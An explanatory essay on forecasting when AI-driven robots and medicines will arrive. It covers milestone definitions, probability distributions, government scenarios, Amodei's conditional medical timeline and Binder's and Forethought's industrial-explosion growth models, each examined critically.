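# Forecasting when AI-enabled robots and medicines will arrive: scenarios, limits and intervals

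## What a capability timeline states

A capability timeline is a forecast of when a technology will be able to do some defined thing, including how unsure the forecaster is about the date. Timelines for artificial intelligence (AI) long dealt mainly with software, such as when a program would translate as well as a person or write working code. Many now deal with fields where software has to act on the physical world. In robotics, companies train AI models to control arms, wheels and humanoid bodies for work that people do by hand. In medicine, researchers use AI to find and design molecules that might become drugs.

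Robots and medicines are useful to study together because they face different limits. A robot company can load a better model into its machines overnight, but it has to build the machines first, and a robot in a home has to handle a different mess every day. A drug company may get a promising molecule from a computer in an afternoon and then spend years finding out what it does in people.

The forecasts come from company executives, surveys of researchers, government planners and independent research groups. Some give a single year, some give a range, and others describe how the next decade might go without assigning probabilities. People often compare them as if they were the same kind of claim, and some of the disagreement over AI and cures, or AI and household robots, is between people who are answering different questions.

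### Fixing the milestone

A forecaster has to define an event before predicting when it will happen. This definition, usually called a milestone, specifies the exact event and a test for whether it has happened. "Robots will fold laundry" is not a milestone because it specifies neither.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews what autonomous robots could do at the start of 2026 and places each task at one of five stages. Medicine has a similar series of stages. The rows below match only in order, and a step that takes a year in one field may take ten in the other.

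| Rung | Robots: state of a task | Medicine: state of a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early research: only fragments shown, core skills unproven even in controlled settings | A molecule binds its target |
| 2 | Significant limits in lab: individual skills shown, under severe constraints | A first person receives a dose |
| 3 | Validated in lab: most skills shown in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | A trial shows that patients benefit |
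| 4 | Pilot deployment: real use, in a limited area or for a limited purpose | A regulator approves the treatment |
| 5 | Production deployment: commercial use with proven economic value, at the required safety and quality | Doctors use it routinely |

Rivière and Denain's laundry task covers t-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets, sweaters and similar items. The robot may take up to ten times as long as a person and does not have to undo any buttons, but the result has to satisfy an average person. In February 2026 they rated this task "validated in lab", although a robot from the company DYNA Robotics had already folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate.

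Uniform towels are much easier to fold than a basket of family clothes. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95% success on t-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its model could also fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. This is evidence of transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks outside its training. But no company had yet used a robot commercially to fold the full range of basic clothing.

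A forecast that commercial laundry-folding robots would arrive by early 2026 was correct if they only had to fold towels, but not if they also had to fold shirts and jeans. The required speed matters just as much. If Rivière and Denain had required the robots to work as fast as a human worker, the same robots would have looked further from the goal.

Even experts give very different dates for milestones that sound alike. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports when 352 machine-learning researchers expected two such milestones. The first was unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was the full automation of labour. The average answer put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away, much later than for the first milestone. A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. The gap probably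 reflects how the researchers interpreted the questions more than what they knew about machines.

A result from November 2026 shows how to use the ladder for medicine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins, a job biologists had relied on specialized software to do. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each with a marked site where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code that generated shapes for these small proteins. A specialized model then proposed a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, for each shape, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make.

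OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 bound IL-17A and only one bound TrkA. When the model redesigned the loops that attach to the target in an antibody that already worked, 128 of 182 versions, or 70%, bound.

All of these results belong to the first stage. The 11% is the share of tested designs that attached to a target protein in a laboratory, not the chance of getting a medicine. That share is not a poor result, since a drug programme needs only a few good binders to continue. But binding does not show that a protein will be useful. The journalist Markus Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to its target without changing the target's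 activity. Researchers would still have to learn how selectively these proteins bind, how stable they are and what they do in living tissue.

Animal tests, human trials and a regulator's review come after that. In NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, industry executives say the stages after discovery take up a significant part of a 10-to-12-year development process. A headline about AI "creating a drug" could refer to any of the five stages, and the first and last are most of a decade apart.

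The first rung also needs its own test. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported higher hit rates. It adds that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand and on what they count as binding.

### A date, a range and a distribution

Once the milestone is defined, a forecaster can give more or less detail about its timing. The simplest forecast is a single date, called a point forecast. A date such as 2032 is ambiguous on its own because it could be the year the forecaster considers most likely, the year the milestone is equally likely to fall before or after, or the earliest year the forecaster considers possible.

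A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Without that probability, readers can't tell whether a forecaster who gives "2029 to 2050" is nearly certain of the range or only 50% confident in it. A full probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible date and to the event never happening, and these probabilities add up to 100%.

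As a hypothetical example, suppose that at the end of 2026 someone forecasts when a robot that folds mixed household laundry will reach production deployment. The last year the forecast covers, 2050, is its horizon.

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 25% | 35% |
| 2031–2032 | 15% | 50% |
| 2033–2036 | 15% | 65% |
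| 2037–2041 | 15% | 80% |
| 2042–2050 | 10% | 90% |
| Not by the end of 2050 | 10% | – |

The mode is the most likely date. Here it falls in 2029–2030, a two-year period to which the forecaster assigns 25% of the probability. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here the end of 2032. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 10% and 90%, here the end of 2028 and the end of 2050. Since 80% of the probability lies between those two dates, the forecaster's 80% prediction interval runs from 2029 through 2050.

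The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed. A robot cannot arrive before today, but it could take decades. Quoting only the most likely date can therefore mislead. The mode in this table is around 2030, but the same forecast gives a 65% chance that the robot will not have arrived by the end of 2030. An average date cannot be calculated because one row in the table has no date. The median can still be found as long as the chance of arrival passes 50% before the horizon.

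*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about a long list of milestones. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 79 years apart but come from the same distribution, so a headline that quoted only one of them could be accurate but very misleading. The median was 2164 in the 2022 survey, so the far end of the distribution is clearly unstable.

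Researchers can ask forecasters for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of being reached, or for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which draws on a 2019 survey, reports results for both. For laundry folding, the median answer was five years for a 50% chance and fifteen years for a 90% chance, or 2024 and 2034. Only three people answered, so the result is a record of what they expected in 2019 and very weak evidence of when robots will fold laundry.

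The word "median" can mislead here because it applies to that result twice. Five years is the middle answer among the respondents, and each answer is itself the median of that respondent's own probability distribution. If the answers clustered tightly, the experts would agree with one another, but each might still be very unsure.

### Scenarios and their missing odds

A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold under stated assumptions. Its main difference from a forecast is that it has no probability until someone assigns one.

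Four scenarios cover the possible dates for a robot or a medicine:

- In the fast scenario, the milestone arrives close to the earliest date that physical, biological and legal limits allow.
- In the central scenario, it arrives about when current trends and comparable past cases suggest, near the forecaster's median.
- In the slow scenario, it arrives well after the trend suggests, because reliability, cost or adoption lags.
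- In the blocked scenario, it does not arrive by the horizon.

In the laundry table, the first row would belong to the fast scenario, the last row to the blocked one, and the rows in between to the central and slow scenarios. If the forecaster draws the boundaries so that each date falls under only one scenario, the four scenarios' probabilities can add up to 100%.

Scenario writing is much older than AI forecasting. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might begin and develop, and later brought the method to civilian forecasting at the Hudson Institute. In the early 1970s, a planning group around Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it and presented Shell's managers with scenarios in which oil became scarce and expensive. The 1973 oil shock made the method famous in business.

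Governments now use scenarios to plan for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five narratives that British departments can test their policies against, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work. Each narrative combines different scores, from 1 to 5, on six uncertainties, including AI capability and how widely people adopt AI. In Slow Burn, AI-guided robots in 2030 do precise, repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. In Take-Off, decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen within years.

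The office does not assign a probability to any of the five scenarios. It says they are tools, not predictions, and that estimating their likelihood is outside the scope of the work. A reader therefore cannot tell whether its experts think Slow Burn is about as likely as Take-Off or twenty times as likely.

Assigning probabilities to the five narratives afterwards would be difficult. They are not mutually exclusive, since the real future may mix elements of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Each narrative also assumes that the UK government makes no policy interventions, although this makes sense in a tool for testing policy.

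The office defends the approach by arguing that more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, but that planners can still ask how a policy would hold up across several different futures. That seems right for finding a plan's weak points, but the approach works less well when money is scarce. A hospital manager who has to choose between training more porters and waiting for robots is giving some futures more weight than others, even if nobody writes the weights down.

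Readers also cannot estimate the odds of an outcome by counting scenarios. If three out of ten scenarios end badly, that is not evidence of a 30% chance of a bad outcome. The experts who drew up the first British set in 2023 started with 32 combinations, cut them to 13 plausible ones and then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The think tank CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, which allow 512 combinations, and ended with about ten scenarios. It dropped futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and large-scale misuse does not follow. CFG says it did not think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers.

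Surveys, by contrast, give numbers that later events can be evidence against, such as a 10% chance by 2037, but they don't describe what would have to happen first. The four scenarios for robots and medicines are useful only if they include both that description and numbers.

### Timelines that count from an assumed event

A conditional timeline counts from an event that may not happen, rather than from today. The most prominent one in medicine comes from Amodei (2024), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives.

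In general use, that phrase means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at most cognitive work. Amodei's definition is stricter. It requires a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that last weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI system could meet some of these conditions years before the others, so a timeline that starts when such AI arrives needs a test for whether it has arrived.

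The date of the medical progress is then a sum:

arrival year = year of powerful AI + delay

Amodei's five to ten years cover only the delay between the arrival of powerful AI and the medical advances. If powerful AI arrives in 2026, the forecast dates are 2031 to 2036. If it arrives in 2035, they are 2040 to 2045, and if it never arrives, there is no date. Amodei once counted from the present instead, writing "7-12 years from now" and noting that this would fit an aggressive AI timeline. That count adds two years to each end of the range, which assumes powerful AI by about late 2026. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further out. Even an arrival in one or two years would move the medical dates to roughly 2032 to 2038.

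Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2030, and a 50% chance that, if it does, a certain treatment follows within ten years. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The overall chance of the treatment by 2040 is somewhat higher, because powerful AI might arrive later and work faster, or researchers might succeed without it. But someone who hears only "probably within ten years of powerful AI" may well assume the chance is much higher than 30%.

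The condition is easy to leave out when the forecast is repeated. In a video for investors released on November 10, 2026, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Counted from the day of the video, the deadline falls in November 2036. For the older forecast to meet it, powerful AI would have to arrive by late 2031 if the delay is five years, and would have to exist already if the delay is ten. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the condition was missing and that the milestone had changed, since the 2024 essay had described a different goal for each of the four diseases. "Relics of the past" would have to rank at or above the top of the medical ladder, and the prediction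 includes no test for whether it has been met.

Robot timelines can also start from the arrival of powerful AI. As Amodei defines it, powerful AI has no body, but it could control any robots that already exist and in theory design better ones. A forecast that household robots will arrive "five years after powerful AI" would still have to allow time for factories to build them.

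## The fast scenario: AI labour removes the main constraint

People who take the fast scenario seriously use much the same argument for robots and for medicines:

1. AI will do expert cognitive work cheaply.
2. A shortage of that work is the main thing holding progress back today.
3. Factories and laboratories can do the remaining work in parallel, or find ways around it.
4. Decades of progress will therefore fit into a few years.

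The main authors assume the first premise, so their timelines are conditional on it. The other premises are easier to check, and how well they hold differs between robotics and medicine. Factories are short of workers, and other factories could in principle build robots to do the work, whereas medicine, on this argument, is short of discoveries, which can't be manufactured.

### Three stages of physical growth

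Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of growth in physical production after AI can automate labour. Davidson and Hadshar present their note as rough work and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow what they do, advise them on the spot and reorganize the factory based on what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output per worker could double as average workers approach the level of the best. Better-run firms could triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it. The combined increase would be twelvefold, which they round to about tenfold.

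The evidence for these factors is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of this may be double counting, since top firms may do well partly because they employ better workers. The tenfold gain also happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. A network of factories, in which machines make parts for other machines, has to be able to reproduce as a whole, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The useful measure in this stage is the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling worldwide took six years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling in this stage to take about one year.

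Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, the number of robots might have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures and doubling takes days or weeks. This estimate is based on animals. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, which shows that fast reproduction is physically possible for something with a brain. It is very weak evidence about machines, because animals can reproduce without manufacturing parts such as electric motors.

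For most forecasts about robots, then, the important number is the first doubling time in the second stage. Forethought estimates it in two ways.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare what they produce in a year with what they are worth. A $1 billion factory that made $1 billion of new machinery a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) This ignores the cost of human labour and the time it takes to build a factory. But a factory without people can run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final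 estimate is one year or less, though the reduction from two years rests on an assumption about management rather than on the data.

The other way is to ask how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back what it cost to build. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

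That is too fast, because the price of today's robots includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. A company might spread that cost over ten years of production, but if the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and companies would have to recover the cost of each new one in a year. Building a factory in weeks would also be far more expensive than building it in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then bring it back down to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

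The two answers agree, but each depends on judgement-based adjustments of a factor of two or more. The appendix deriving them also gives a more cautious conclusion than the summary: an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years". One to three years is probably a fairer reading than one year.

### An economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaced these rough ratios with government data on the whole US economy. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, counts time from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he wrote that current systems were not close to this and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

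Binder's method, input-output analysis, dates from the 1930s, when the economist Wassily Leontief began recording what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

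Binder uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which $100 of machines produce $60 of new machines a year, after covering materials and wear. If all the new machines are put to use immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

With hundreds of industries, each needing goods from the others, the calculation becomes

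x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's annual output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Nothing is left over for consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that can sustain it. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by g.

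Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year. Even with the time it takes to build factories included, output would double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half of its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

Growth is slower today mostly because less output is reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would make little sense, because nobody would be available to staff them. The tables show that existing kinds of machines could reproduce quickly if there were enough workers to run them, which is fairly good support for the premise that labour is the main constraint on robots.

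It is less certain that the replacement labour would be cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Each robot also needs computing power to control it. Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), puts the cost of one AI server and its share of a data centre at $425,000, and estimates that the server could replace over a hundred workers. This estimate uses a middle value for the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, the server would replace about one worker.

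Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own numbers suggest a somewhat larger effect. In the technical account, the doubling time is about 15 months at his central costs. It rises to just over two years if the price of robot bodies and the need for computing both increase tenfold and machines keep today's operating hours. In a discussion of the work, he accepted that AI a thousand times less efficient than assumed could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected the cost to fall before long.

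Other obstacles look more manageable. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, partly because a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Some tasks might still need people. Binder argues that if humans had to do one task in every twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This would work less well if the remaining tasks needed rare skills or years of training.

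### Getting from today's economy to that one

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already organized around machinery, metals and construction, but the United States in 2026 is organized around consumer goods and services and has very few autonomous robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the shift from one to the other, using a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables and keeping everyone's consumption at today's level.

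Machinery and metals double within months in this model, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything else uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

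| Utilities output, compared with today | Machines keep today's hours | Machines run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that a new plant starts working as soon as it is paid for. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years even if machines run around the clock. If the economy also invested only 30% of its output and new capital took a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Binder's main estimate is that electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

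In the model, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year. As a check, Binder cites a supply-chain analysis by Epoch AI, which found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

The result depends little on how much is invested. In a simplified version of the model, about 13% of US output goes into building an autonomous sector each year, and the economy's total output doubles in five years. If the share is only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The autonomous sector starts roughly 130 times smaller in that case, but it makes up the difference in about seven doublings, each of which takes about a year.

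The main structural difference between robots and medicines is that robots can build more robots, so a slow start matters little after a decade. Binder's timeline describes factories better than homes, because the economy in his calculation consists of robotic arms, excavators, cranes and other industrial machines. He points out that whether AI can replace a babysitter makes no difference to growth. In the early years, investors would probably send scarce robots wherever they earned the most. A robot that folds a family's laundry could come soon afterwards, but his calculation does not include a date for it.

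### A century of biology in a decade

A new medicine does not build the next one, so Amodei used a different argument in his 2024 essay, based on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot, and a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow may gain equally little from another genius. Predicting what very capable AI would do for a field therefore requires asking what else the work needs and which of those things would run short first.

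Amodei argues that the speed of experiments, the shortage of clean data and the complexity of living things limit what AI can do in biology. Human rules add another limit when trials begin. He expects these factors to hold AI back a good deal at first and less over time, because intelligence can find ways around them. Researchers might, for example, invent an experiment in a dish to learn what they now learn from live animals.

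He also argues that people underestimate AI in biology because they think of it as a tool for analysing data, which cannot improve the data it receives. He has in mind a virtual biologist that would design experiments, run them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people, and invent new measurement methods.

Amodei thinks that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living systems, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the normal rate, 50 years of progress would take five years and 100 years would take ten, which gives the range in his forecast. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

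Amodei gives several reasons to think that skill limits these discoveries. A small number of researchers make them, and often the same people make more than one. Many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody realized for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Successful projects have often been small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

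This is suggestive, but each observation has another explanation. Scientists who make one famous discovery get better laboratories, better students and more freedom to take risks, so some would succeed again even if skill mattered less. The delay over CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity because we now know which odd finding about bacteria was worth pursuing, but in the 1980s there must have been thousands of others. More intelligence would surely help in choosing among them, but a tenfold gain is a guess, as Amodei himself says.

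If half of progress speeds up tenfold and the other half carries on as before, the overall rate is 5.5 times today's. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years about 27. To reach the full 50 to 100 years, the rest of biology and medicine has to speed up as well. Amodei expects it would, because he believes most of it follows from the major discoveries. That may be right for laboratory research, but it is harder to believe for the steps that involve patients.

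Some laboratories are already testing a modest version of the idea that cognitive work is the constraint. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that take on the analysis, annotation and coordination that can make research projects take years. Jonah Cool, Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships, told the magazine that Amodei's essay had inspired him. If these agents save a lot of time, that will be evidence that a shortage of skilled attention caused at least part of the delay in biology.

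### Why not a century in one year

Even if AI can make progress ten times faster, Amodei is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both positions follow from his view of experiments, though they sound inconsistent.

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and some facts about living things cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. Researchers have to try something, wait for the result and try again. Suppose a new technique needs six rounds of animal experiments in sequence, and each round takes four months. The technique will take two years to develop. Running a thousand such projects in parallel would produce more techniques by the end of those two years, but none of them sooner. A century of progress in one year would require almost everything, including animal experiments and the design of new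 equipment, to work the first time.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raises the opposite objection in the discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years and gives no reason why it should stop there. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote. He expects that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. For example, doubling a system's intelligence would not shorten the time a laboratory has to wait for cells to grow.

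Clinical trials are an obvious example of such waiting. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He says a very effective drug could get through in about a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its length, because a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed but not much shorter.

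Teslo's other objection concerns the quality of the drugs. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from experiments in laboratory dishes and animals, which are imperfect guides to the human body. To predict reliably what will work in people, they need data from human trials, so better AI depends partly on the slow step it is supposed to speed up. Small early trials could supply much of the missing data, but a forecaster should not assume near-perfect drugs in the first years after powerful AI arrives.

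### What Amodei has said since

The size of Amodei's claim has hardly changed. In January 2026 he still expected a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, and added in a footnote that many effects on society might come a few years after the technology. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, he repeated his 2024 figure in August and said he expected early signs of progress in the coming months.

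In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei was more specific about the steps between powerful AI and new medicines. He called the arrival of powerful AI "the starting gun", after which someone has to make the biological discovery, manufacture the drug, get it through the regulators and deliver it to patients. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and people are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after a vaccine became available. He expected AI's benefits to spread faster than those of any earlier technology, but still within limits. His hunch, at about 50/50, was that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

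In July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around science. His forecast requires that rate of progress, so by his own account the five to ten years had not yet begun.

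Two months later, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on this type of discovery, a tool that could be useful across much of biology. One candidate is far from a tenfold increase in the rate of such discoveries, and researchers would first have to show that it works as a tool. In the headline, as in the investor video in November, the decade starts from the present and there is no mention of powerful AI.

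### Whether cognitive skill brings dexterity

For robots, the argument works only if AI that is good at thinking is also good at handling objects. Binder believes it would be, because an AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and so would have the skills to control a robot body.

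He adds that robot bodies are already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-part hook that has no sense of touch. Factories could also change to suit the machines, for instance by mounting a tool on a robot's arm so that it needs no fingers.

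This is convincing about hardware for many industrial jobs, but less so about timing. Forethought expects AI to automate physical tasks after cognitive ones, because physical tasks are more varied, happen in messier environments, and are expensive to collect data about. Programmers leave a written record of their work, but there is no comparable record of how people do physical tasks such as picking up wet towels.

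Progress so far fits that order. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing problems in mathematics. In the same period, one of the better laundry robots succeeded with items such as jeans three times out of four. Amodei's definition of powerful AI is about intellectual work and the ability to operate equipment through a computer, while Binder's definition of AGI requires the skills behind every remote job. A system could probably meet most of Amodei's definition before it met Binder's, so "five years after powerful AI" and "five years after AGI" could be years apart.

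### Whether old tables can describe a robot economy

Binder agrees that his data, which come from an economy of human workers, are a poor fit for an automated one, but he thinks this makes his estimate too cautious. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) recalculates the growth rate after redesigning production for machines. In this redesign, offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems disappear, and managers bring average plants closer to the best ones. Companies also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

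Some old methods also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one, but needed less machinery per ton of steel. Companies abandoned such mills because labour was expensive. If robots made labour cheap, the older design would let industry grow faster. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

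He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which by itself gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The other changes depend on economists' estimates from small wage shifts or from differences between existing plants, and he warns against taking some of the results too seriously.

The tables could also mislead in the opposite direction, because the industry that matters most is missing from them. No American sector made general-purpose robots in 2017, so Binder approximated one as a mix of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Advanced computer chips are another weak spot. Readers of his work suggested that chip factories might hold everything else back because they are complex and slow to build. Binder was sceptical, since chips make up a small share of the capital, but said he had not investigated in detail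 and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. This is possible because an industry average can easily conceal one machine that only a few companies know how to build.

Input-output tables have a good record in forecasting. In 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead in an economy where people still did the work. Binder's tables are good evidence that growth could be several times faster than today, but much weaker evidence for choosing between eight months and two years.

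### Possible and likely

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted it objected that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

Binder argues that competition would push everyone towards rapid growth, because countries and companies that reinvested most of their output would soon overtake those that did not. He doubts that bans would hold. He also argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that they may be right.

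The criticism still seems correct. Binder's transition model assumes a planner who directs investment perfectly from the first day, and his growth rates are the highest that the data permit. These rates help establish the earliest feasible date, which a fast scenario needs, but they don't give the probability of finishing near that date.

Even people who accept the premise about AI disagree on the pace. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, which would double the economy in roughly four to seven years. Binder measures physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference alone can't explain such a wide gap.

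The arrival date of AGI is even more uncertain. Binder says that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of delay in adopting it hardly matter by comparison. The following dates use 2030 and 2050 as hypothetical starting points for both fields.

| Assumed arrival of the AI | US electricity output doubles (about 4 years later) | 50 to 100 years of biological progress (5 to 10 years later) |
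|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2034 | 2035–2040 |
| 2050 | 2054 | 2055–2060 |

The rows differ only because the AI is assumed to arrive at different times. To give the fast scenario a probability, a forecaster would also need to estimate how closely factories, laboratories and regulators would keep to the fastest schedule once the AI arrived.

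## Physical and biological limits on the earliest date

An earliest feasible date is the soonest a milestone could occur if AI sped up every step that it can. The fast scenario depends on such dates, but few people have tried to work them out for particular technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, and much less about how difficult it will be to develop any one thing with it. The essay, from July 2026, proposes three steps:

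1. Pick a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. Make explicit assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and which machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AI workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

To address the objection that nobody can predict what a much smarter AI would do, Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AIs as good as top human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they could not, the exercise still helps to show what people disagree about.

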